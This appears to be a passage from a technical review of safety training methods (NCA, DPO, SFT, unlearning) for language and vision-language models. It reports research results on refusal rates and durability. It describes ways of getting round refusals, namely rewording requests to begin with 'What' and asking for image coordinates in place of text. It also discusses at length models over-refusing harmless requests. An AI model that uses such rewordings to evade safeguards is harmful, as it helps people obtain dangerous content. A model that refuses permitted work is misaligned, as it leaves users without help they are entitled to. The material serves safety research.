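Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) showed in *Safety Mirage* how strong such a shortcut can be. They studied LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, after supervised fine-tuning on VLGuard, a set of safe and unsafe requests with images. More than 80% of VLGuard's safe requests begin with "What". All the requests that begin with "Share" are unsafe, and the model is trained to refuse them.

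They then reworded unsafe requests to begin with "What" and safe requests to begin with "Share". The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model. VQAv2 is a general test of answering questions about images.

| Training | Unsafe answers, original wording | Unsafe answers, "What" | Over-refusal, original wording | Over-refusal, "Share" | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.25% | 90.27% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 78.53% |
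| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.23% | 54.98% | 4.48% | 91.76% | 78.23% |
| NPO | 2.49% | 12.92% | 2.51% | 11.69% | 77.34% |
| RMU | 1.29% | 10.18% | 1.25% | 7.56% | 77.04% |

The "What" column slightly overstates the word's effect, because the attacker had three rewordings and needed only one to work. But even one rewording raised the fine-tuned model's rate from 0.23% to about 25%, and paraphrases without "What" remained ineffective. Masking "What" in the input also made the model more likely to refuse.

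This did not show up in the general vision scores. Supervised fine-tuning lowered scores by 0.3 points on VQAv2, 0.4 on TextVQA and 1.2 on ScienceQA, and raised the VizWiz score by 2.9. On a second safety dataset, SPA-VL, over-refusal rose from 14.7% to 68.7% without any rewording.

The shortcut comes from the data, so a model trained with NCA would probably learn it too. If every request that begins with "Share" has a refusal as its chosen response, raising that refusal's likelihood strengthens the link between "Share" and refusing under any loss. NCA could also penalise refusals of safe requests, but this would help only if some of those requests began with "Share".

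The two methods that resisted the attack, NPO and RMU, are forms of machine unlearning, which tries to remove harmful knowledge without teaching a particular refusal. NPO's loss has the same form as NCA's term for the rejected response:

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-r_\theta)$$

This is weak evidence for NCA, however. Chen, Yao and colleagues trained with NPO on unsafe requests alone, without harmful answers, and combined the loss with ordinary training on safe data. The model refused only 51% of the unsafe requests and gave irrelevant responses to another 46%. A model trained with RMU, which scrambles the internal representation of unsafe material, gave irrelevant responses to 94%. NCA would also train the model on a chosen refusal, which should produce more real refusals but would bring back the labels that made the shortcut possible.

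### Contrasting images as well as answers

In *ContraSafe-VL*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a dataset meant to stop models from helping to plan an event when the picture shows a riot, and from refusing to write an article against domestic violence because the picture is disturbing.

The dataset has 53,101 requests with images, including 10,115 pairs with the same text but different images, one safe and one unsafe. One request is about how to configure attachments to shoot a group of people from a long distance, which would be harmless with a picture of a camera and dangerous with a picture of a rifle. An image-editing model produced the second image of each pair. Some edits made a safe image unsafe and others did the reverse, so that traces of editing wouldn't reveal which request in a pair was unsafe.

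Earlier datasets may allow shortcuts because their images barely affect how safe a request seems. In a separate measurement, a judge model rated the safety of requests from 1 to 5, with and without their images. Adding the image changed the average by only about 0.2 points in SPA-VL and Safe RLHF-V, another safety dataset. In the contrasting pairs, the same texts averaged 3.84 alone, 4.26 with the safe image and 2.51 with the unsafe one.

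Wu and colleagues trained with DPO on pairs of answers and added a second loss, CoPO, that compares images. For an answer $y$ chosen for image $m$, and the contrasting image $m'$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(m,q,y)-r_\theta(m',q,y)\big)$$

They also included a small supervised term. For comparison, they trained the same starting models on four other preference datasets, without CoPO. For each starting model, the table shows the safest of the four results. Safety is the average share of responses judged harmless on eight benchmarks, and general vision is the average score on MMStar, RealWorldQA and MathVision.

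| Model | Measure | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Best other dataset | ContraSafe-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Safety | 71.49 | 87.14 | 95.46 | 96.89 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | General vision | 46.92 | 46.65 | 46.40 | 45.96 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Safety | 80.84 | 88.98 | 96.14 | 96.93 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | General vision | 56.82 | 55.54 | 55.28 | 57.64 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Safety | 92.03 | 90.52 | 95.27 | 96.35 |
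| Qwen3-VL-8B | General vision | 66.27 | 64.57 | 62.27 | 65.72 |

Qwen2-VL's over-refusal rate was 4.06% after training on 1,000 examples, 8.86% after 20,000, and 6.26% after the full dataset, so it didn't rise steadily with more data. The paper reports that ContraSafe-VL gave a better balance of safety and over-refusal than the other datasets on all three models, but shows the comparison only in charts.

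Removing the image pairs and CoPO made this balance worse on Qwen2-VL. Keeping CoPO but replacing the contrasting image with a random crop of the original also made it worse, which suggests that the contrasting image has to change the right answer. ContraSafe-VL's lead in safety over the other datasets is small, and the tests may favour it because SingGuard-8B, the model that judged safety, was also one of the three judges that labelled the dataset's requests.

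The benefit of contrasting images should hold under NCA, since the data supply it. A developer could also put CoPO's comparison into the NCA loss by treating the answer with the matching image as chosen and the same answer with the contrasting image as rejected:

$$-\log\sigma(r_m)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_m)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_{m'})$$

Here $r_m$ and $r_{m'}$ are the answer's implicit rewards with the two images. Suppose a refusal's implicit reward falls from 0 to −0.8 with the rifle and to −1.8 with the camera. CoPO's loss drops from 0.693 to 0.313, even though the refusal has become less likely with the rifle, where it is the right answer. The NCA version's loss rises from 1.386 to 1.433, so training would push the reward with the rifle back up. CCA similarly compares a right and a wrong label for one image, and in that setting DPO collapsed while scoring the labels separately worked.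 That makes the NCA version worth trying, although the supervised term that Wu and colleagues added may already prevent most of the fall.

### When DPO made a model less safe

In *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts*, Qu, Backes and Zhang (2025) studied the simpler task of judging whether an image is safe. Given four options, LLaVA-7B picked out the unsafe concept in an image 93% of the time. But it called only 37% of the unsafe images unsafe, compared with 95% of the same concepts described in text, so safety learned from text evidently doesn't always extend to images.

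The researchers tried three training methods to close this gap. For supervised fine-tuning, they used a fixed template containing the verdict and the name of the concept. For DPO, they used the same template as the chosen response and its opposite as the rejected one. For PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers and was rewarded for a correct verdict and for length.

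| Training | Unsafe images judged correctly | Safe images judged correctly | MME (general vision) | LLaVABench (harder questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 96.2% | 0.787 | 0.629 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 97.4% | 98.0% | 0.743 | 0.373 |
| DPO | 31.3% | 98.3% | 0.702 | 0.610 |
| PPO | 88.4% | 92.2% | 0.783 | 0.591 |

This experiment didn't measure refusal, so its closest counterpart to over-refusal is mistakes on safe images. The model trained with PPO had an error rate of 7.8% on these images, compared with 3.8% for the original model. The safe images were ordinary ImageNet pictures, which are an easier test than harmless pictures that look disturbing would be.

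DPO made the model worse at recognising unsafe images. Its chosen and rejected responses differed in little more than the words "safe" and "unsafe", and Razin and colleagues linked such closely matched pairs to a fall in the likelihood of the chosen response. That could explain the result, but Qu and colleagues don't report likelihoods, so the explanation is untested. NCA would start in the same direction as DPO and might recover later, so there is no strong reason to expect it either to fail as DPO did or to match the 97.4% of supervised fine-tuning. It might damage open-ended answers less than supervised fine-tuning did, because its limit would stop the model from imitating the template so closely.

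### Refusing to point at something

Some vision-language models can answer with coordinates, such as a box around an object. A program can then click on the object or a robot can pick it up. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) made the same harmful requests in two forms, one asking for text and the other for coordinates. In one example, a user asked where in a room someone could inject drugs without staff noticing. The model declined to answer in words but drew a box around a suitable spot.

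All five models tested refused less often when asked for coordinates than for text. On VLSU, a benchmark of direct harm, average refusal was 62.9% for text and 19.4% for coordinates. A system prompt that told Qwen3-VL-8B how to refuse in coordinates raised its refusal rate from 9.7% to 39.5%. However, the model then also refused 43.7% of VLSU's harmless text requests, up from none.

They then ran supervised fine-tuning on small datasets of 120 to 300 refusals, up to 2,200 harmless examples and 1,548 ordinary pointing tasks. They also trained versions of Qwen3-VL-8B with safety data in only one of the two forms. MOSSBench contains harmless requests that may look unsafe, and PointArena tests whether the model points at the right object.

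| Measure | Before | Both forms | Text form only | Coordinate form only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful coordinate requests, VLSU | 9.7% | 96.5% | 1.8% | 94.2% |
| Refusal of harmful text requests, VLSU | 78.0% | 92.9% | 86.5% | 95.6% |
| Over-refusal, MOSSBench | 15.3% | 24.7% | 27.3% | 55.0% |
| Correct pointing, PointArena | 65.5% | 65.4% | 65.9% | 68.2% |

With both forms, refusal of harmful coordinate requests rose by 87 points and pointing was unaffected, but the model refused almost a quarter of the harmless requests in MOSSBench. A second model, VisionReasoner-7B, went from 3.9% to 97.4% on VLSU, while its over-refusal on MOSSBench rose from 2.3% to 13.0%. The study measured capability only with PointArena, so the effect on ordinary questions about images is unknown. In another run without the harmless examples designed to prevent over-refusal, Qwen3-VL refused every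 harmless coordinate request in a test about social bias.

Training on text refusals alone had no effect on how the model handled requests for coordinates. NCA would probably show the same pattern, because it also trains only on the responses in the data. A developer would need training data with refusals in both text and coordinate form, as well as harmless requests in both forms with a refusal as the rejected response.

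The jump to 96.5% is less certain to carry over to NCA. Supervised fine-tuning can keep raising the likelihood of a refusal, but NCA limits how far that likelihood can rise, so refusals could stay rare if the model almost always returned boxes before training. A short stage of supervised fine-tuning before NCA, like the one Wu and colleagues used before DPO, would therefore be safer.

### An experiment that would test NCA

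ContraSafe-VL has the data for a direct test of DPO against NCA. Researchers could fine-tune one model on the chosen answers in that data and use the result as both the starting point and the reference model. From there, they would train four versions, using DPO or NCA, each with and without the comparison between images. Each version would need repeated runs at several values of beta. They could leave out the supervised term at first, since it might hide a difference in how well the two losses keep refusals likely.

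The evaluation would use the same safety and general vision benchmarks as before, with a judge that had no part in labelling the data, and would add MOSSBench to measure over-refusal. Two further checks would show what the model had learned. The first would reword requests so that they begin with words common in only the safe or only the unsafe training data. The second would keep the text of a request and swap its image. A model that uses the image should change its answer when the safe picture replaces the unsafe one, while a model that relies on wording should refuse both or neither.

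If the data matter more than the loss, both NCA and DPO should fail the image swap when trained without contrasting images and do much better when trained with them. NCA would have an advantage if models trained with it kept the right refusals likely and refused fewer harmless requests than DPO models at the same level of safety. If DPO matched it on both, there would be little reason to choose NCA for vision-language models.

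## Do refusal gains carry over to new requests, and do they last?

Refusals that a model learns from one set of dangerous prompts usually carry over to new ones, but how well depends on the training method. Models also start to refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, and further training on ordinary data can undo most of the learned refusals. In the Falcon experiment, NCA reduced harmful answers to adversarial prompts outside its training data. The rest of the evidence comes from text-only models trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and other losses. None of these models was trained with NCA, so any conclusion about NCA drawn from them is a hypothesis.

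### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared how models respond to toxic prompts and to harmless but "seemingly toxic" ones, such as a question about killing a Python process. They fine-tuned the base versions of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then responded safely to over 90% of toxic prompts and the smallest to about three-quarters, but all three refused more than 20% of the harmless prompts.

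Refusals of the two kinds of prompt rose together during training. Even for an ordinary request to describe how a hurricane forms, the small Qwen model's probability of answering with a common refusal phrase reached about 10% in the early and middle stages, although its answers were still good.

The explanation starts from what one training step on a prompt $x$ does to another prompt $x'$. If the step makes a refusal $y$ more likely on $x$, then to a first approximation

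$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x')\approx\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and each gradient lists how the log-probability responds to every parameter. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the refusal's gradient is $(3,4)$ on a request for a phishing email, $(3,3)$ on a question about spotting phishing, and $(1,-0.5)$ on the hurricane question. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on the first prompt raises the refusal's log-probability by 0.25 there, by 0.21 on the harmless lookalike, and by 0.01 on the hurricane question.

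Lu and colleagues used 25 prompts of each kind to measure the part of this similarity that comes from the prompts rather than the response, looking only at the first token. The similarity between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts was high from the start and hardly changed during training, so the model never learned to treat them differently. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the two refusal rates rising together.

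### Separating the prompts before safety training

Their remedy is an extra stage before ordinary supervised safety training, called discernment via contrastive refinement. It has little to do with NCA despite the similar name, because it compares the model's internal representations of prompts and uses no responses marked better or worse. The loss pulls together the representations of prompts of the same kind and pushes those of toxic prompts away from those of harmless prompts that seem toxic. It is applied at a middle layer, and all later layers stay frozen. The training data are 500 toxic prompts and 250 seemingly toxic ones from XSTest.

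The table compares this with supervised fine-tuning alone and with adding the lookalikes to the supervised data. The over-refusal score is the unweighted average of four benchmarks. It excludes XSTest because the training data included XSTest prompts.

| Model | Measure | Supervised only | Lookalikes added | Contrastive stage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Over-refusal | 22.5% | 22.5% | 11.8% |
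| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Safe responses to toxic prompts | 72% | 77% | 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Over-refusal | 28.0% | 22.5% | 12.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Safe responses to toxic prompts | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | Over-refusal | 18.3% | 18.3% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Safe responses to toxic prompts | 93% | 91% | 91% |

The extra stage roughly halved over-refusal and lowered safety by at most two points. Adding the same lookalikes to the supervised data helped only Qwen 2.5 7B, mostly on one benchmark. General ability fell a little with the extra stage. MMLU scores dropped by one or two points, and Llama's score on OpenBookQA, a science test, fell from 45% to 39%. A GPT-4o-mini judge also preferred the two larger models' answers slightly more often without the extra stage. Refusals were counted by a filter that looks for typical refusal phrases, so it could miss unusual wordings.

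*SafeEvo* (2026) reports a similar side effect with a different remedy. Supervised safety training raised Llama 3 8B's over-refusal on XSTest from 0.8% to 18.8%, while a method that changes the model's parameters less broadly raised it only to 1.6%. On Mistral 7B the gap was much smaller, with 7.6% over-refusal after supervised training and 5.6% after the other method.

### Why NCA alone doesn't prevent over-refusal

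NCA's loss is a sum of terms for the individual responses in its data, as *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) notes, so a prompt that is absent from the data has no term. After one NCA step on a dangerous prompt $x$, the refusal's log-probability on a harmless lookalike $x'$ changes by about

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x')\approx\eta\beta\Big[\big(1-\tfrac32\sigma(r_w)\big)\,g'\cdot g_w-\tfrac12\sigma(r_l)\,g'\cdot g_l\Big]$$

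Here $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the refusal and the harmful answer on $x$, and $g'$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the refusal on $x'$. Both implicit rewards are computed on the dangerous prompt $x$, so the formula doesn't measure how much more likely refusal has already become on the lookalike $x'$.

At a beta of 0.1, NCA can make the refusal up to 1,024 times more likely on the dangerous prompt. If the refusal's log-probability rises 80% as much on the lookalike prompt, it becomes 256 times more likely there. Its probability would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 40 without affecting the loss.

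Models trained with NCA might still over-refuse less than models trained with supervised fine-tuning. Once NCA stops pushing up the probability of the refusal, that push no longer spills over to similar prompts. But if making the harmful answer less likely also makes refusals more likely on similar prompts, that spillover continues.

A developer can include harmless lookalikes in NCA training by adding pairs in which the refusal is the rejected response. The supervised data in Lu and colleagues' comparison contained only good answers, so their weak result doesn't show that NCA would fail. Because the gradients are similar, making refusal less likely on a lookalike would still make it less likely on the dangerous prompt until the model learns to separate the two. Running the contrastive stage first could reduce this conflict. The resulting model would then serve as both NCA's starting point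 and its reference.

### New kinds of harmful request

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) tested how well several methods work on unfamiliar prompts. They started with LLaMA-7B, an older model, fine-tuned on ordinary instructions without safety data. They trained copies of this fine-tuned model with DPO, PPO, KTO and ORPO on a mix of general data and safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF. For comparison, they also used PPO's reward model to pick the best of 16 responses from the starting model.

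The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered with harmful content when sampled at a low temperature. The PKU-SafeRLHF prompts were new but of the same kind as those used in training, and the other two datasets were used to test generalisation.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| Best of 16 responses | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
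| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

On prompts from the same source as the training data, the four trained models were within six percentage points of each other. The gap was much wider on DataAdvisor, where DPO and PPO answered fewer than 3% of the harmful requests while KTO and ORPO answered more than a third. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the responses, and it agreed with human annotators on safety 98.4% of the time.

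DPO and KTO were the most accurate on unfamiliar ordinary instructions. PPO best balanced short answers with refusals that offer a safe alternative. By one measure of variety, training with every loss except ORPO made a model's responses to the same prompt more alike.

KTO is the method here most like NCA, so its weaker generalisation is mild evidence that NCA may also generalise less well. But Janiak and colleagues used a beta of 0.5 for KTO and 0.1 for DPO, and tuned only PPO's penalty for departing from the reference model. KTO's larger beta may have kept the model from changing enough.

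They tuned that penalty because false refusals rose steeply once PPO's divergence from the reference model exceeded about 6. If over-refusal grows with distance from the reference, NCA could produce less of it than DPO, since NCA moved less far from its reference model on UltraFeedback. However, the PPO study measured false refusals only on ordinary requests, which the final models rarely refused. It did not test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

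DPO generalised very differently in two other studies. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compares it with methods that adjust a model's internal activations, and found that DPO transferred best across subjects, especially from training on one area of harm to safety in general. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model that, after DPO training, ranked nearly all its training pairs correctly but refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

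*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* attributes this to the difference between scoring two given texts and writing freely. The first token the model generates largely determines whether it refuses, and a model with a strong tendency to comply can keep complying even after the scores change a lot. NCA's training figures can miss this problem too, because a refusal can reach NCA's limit while the model still very rarely produces it. Developers therefore need to test what the model writes on new prompts as well as watch `rewards/chosen`.

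### Stock refusals and further training

Developers often fine-tune a safe model again for a new task, and this can weaken its refusals even when the new data is harmless. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, attribute part of this effect to stock phrases in refusals. Half of Llama 3 8B Instruct's responses to 1,000 harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". For ordinary instructions, no five-word opening accounted for more than about 1% of responses.

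They call such refusals outlier modes, meaning that the original model finds them improbable and that they barely depend on the prompt. To measure the first property, they use perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big)$$

A response has a perplexity of 4 if each of its tokens has a probability of one in four, and less natural responses have higher perplexity.

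In one experiment, learning a stock refusal resembled memorising a string. A model was trained to answer every harmful prompt with either the same refusal or the same unrelated sentence. It learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps and repeated them on new harmful prompts. Gradients were also similar in size for the fixed refusal (58.6) and an arbitrary fixed string (54.4), but much smaller for safe responses written for each prompt (7.3).

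They then compared three kinds of supervised safety data. Each set had 1,000 harmful prompts and 9,000 ordinary ones. The responses to the harmful prompts were stock refusals in one set, an instruction-tuned model's usual responses in another, and, in the third, responses that explained why the request was harmful and redirected the user. They trained models on these sets, then on another 10,000 ordinary instructions. The table shows the share of harmful responses on AdvBench before and after that further training.

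| Model | Stock refusals | Usual responses | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 46.5% → 63.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 37.7% → 68.7% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Explanations gave the best result at both stages on every model. But they clearly slowed the loss of safety only on Llama, where the share of harmful answers rose by 26 points instead of 38. On Qwen it rose by 30 points with explanations and by 26 with stock refusals, so explanations ended with a lower share only because they started with one. In the end, all the models still gave harmful answers to most harmful prompts.

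The advantage on Llama also held after training on 7,473 school mathematics problems. The refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 60.6% to 16.2% for the model trained on stock refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% for the one trained on explanations. More natural wording therefore helped refusals last. It didn't make them more selective, since over-refusal on XSTest, measured before any further training, was about the same for both models, at 9.2% and 9.6%.

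DPO didn't prevent the loss of refusal gains either. After Zhang and colleagues used it to train Mistral 7B Instruct on PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, the model gave harmful responses to 0.06% of AdvBench prompts, but further ordinary training raised this to 75.4%. When they instead used pairs chosen from the model's own responses for safety and helpfulness, the final figure was still 71.3%.

A more direct test of wording used Alpaca-7B. Every run drew the chosen responses from the same candidates, and only the rule for picking among the safe ones changed. After DPO, 14.8% of the model's responses were harmful when the most natural candidates were picked, and 12.9% when the least natural were picked. Further training reversed the order, with 58.6% harmful for the most natural and 65.8% for the least, so a safety test right after DPO would have favoured the dataset that led to more harmful responses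 later.

Perplexity is only a rough guide to durability. It correlated with the rise in harmfulness at between 0.49 and 0.67 within each model and dataset, but at only 0.28 when Zhang and colleagues pooled the results. Length, variety and attention to the particular request also changed along with perplexity. In two general tests with adversarial prompts, the more natural DPO data gave safer models. On a strict measure of usable harmful detail, however, training on explanations did worse than training on stock refusals, with 5.2% of responses qualifying compared with 4.0%. It did better on a looser measure.

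### How NCA's pull toward the data could affect durability

NCA trains the model more strongly towards the chosen refusals than DPO does, so their wording may matter more. This could help the refusals last if they are varied, fit the request and sound like the model. But if every dangerous prompt is paired with the same stock sentence, NCA would reinforce the kind of refusal that Zhang and colleagues found fragile.

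The limit at $\ln2$ complicates both cases. It could stop a very improbable stock refusal from dominating the model's output, but it might also leave the refusal too weak to work. The explanations in the Llama experiment averaged 117 words, or perhaps 150 tokens, so at a beta of 0.1 NCA could raise each token's probability by only about 5% on average. But the gain doesn't have to be spread evenly, and most of it could go to the first few words, which determine whether the model refuses. That would be enough to teach refusal, but Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found safety is easily lost when it depends only on the opening tokens.

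NCA compares the model with the reference model only during training, so nothing keeps refusals likely if a developer later fine-tunes the model with an ordinary supervised loss. NCA also keeps the model close to its starting point, which might make the old behaviour easier to restore. None of the experiments tests this.

How well refusal lasts depends partly on factors other than the safety loss. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two versions of a model, one that finished pretraining on web text and one that finished on safety-related text. The same further training taught both a task equally well, but refusal fell by 18.2 points in the web-text version and 10.5 in the safety-text version. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, DPO still resisted adversarial prompts best after ordinary fine-tuning, even though one type of attack succeeded 13 percentage points more often than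 before. A fair test of NCA's durability would therefore have to apply NCA and the loss it is compared with to the same starting model, then give both resulting models the same later training.

### Where refusal sits inside the model

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), a separate group from BSO's developers, looked for the internal source of these differences. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on responses that reason about safety before deciding, and ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised training. They measured resistance to adversarial prompts with StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and over-refusal with XSTest.

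| Model | Measure | Before | Supervised | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attack success, StrongREJECT | 65.5% | 34.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attack success, WildJailbreak | 55.5% | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Over-refusal | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Attack success, StrongREJECT | 72.1% | 31.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Attack success, WildJailbreak | 59.1% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% |
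| Gemma 2 9B | Over-refusal | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | Attack success, StrongREJECT | 33.3% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | Attack success, WildJailbreak | 51.2% | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | Over-refusal | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

ORPO resisted attacks best on all three models, although it generalised worst of the four trained losses in Janiak and colleagues' study and barely improved Falcon. Because rankings can reverse like this, it is risky to predict NCA's rank from a related loss. The training data also differed, with the two supervised methods using 20,000 prompts and ORPO, which needs pairs, using a separate set of 11,179.

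The study then examined whether any method gave three properties together. Refusal should depend on many parts of the model, so that disabling a few can't remove it. Pushing the model towards safety should not reduce its general ability. And developers should be able to correct its safety behaviour with small, targeted changes.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of each model that affect refusal by swapping internal activations between runs on harmful and harmless prompts and measuring how refusal changed. In Llama, a single attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) had the largest effect after supervised training. After ORPO, the effects were spread over several larger blocks. In Gemma, both methods spread refusal almost evenly, and training with reasoning produced a different structure.

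For the other two properties, they added a "refusal direction" to the activations, computed from their average difference between harmful and harmless prompts. On Llama, this sharply reduced general ability. At moderate strength, it lowered MMLU accuracy from 35.5% to 16.5% after supervised training, from 31.5% to 24.5% after training with reasoning, and from 28.5% to 11.5% after ORPO. Doubling the strength left almost no correct answers. On Gemma, accuracy hardly changed under any method. Steering Gemma's ORPO version away from refusal also cut over-refusal from 31.2% to 20.4% with little loss of safety, but adjusting a single attention head didn't work.

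They conclude that no method gave all three properties. The models trained with reasoning were partly correctable but had to write out their reasoning before answering, which takes time and computing power. ORPO refused too much. This conclusion covers only three methods on three models of similar size, so it doesn't prove that the properties conflict. Gemma came close when trained with reasoning. It resisted most StrongREJECT attacks, refused only 0.8% of the harmless lookalikes, and kept its accuracy when pushed towards refusal.

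NCA might produce refusals more like those from supervised training and ORPO than those from training with reasoning. Supervised training and ORPO gave similar refusal directions on all three models, and both, like NCA, directly make a chosen response more likely. But the content of the responses may matter more than the loss. A developer could train with NCA on chosen responses that include reasoning about the request and rejected ones that include bad reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues leave combining preference training with reasoning for future work.
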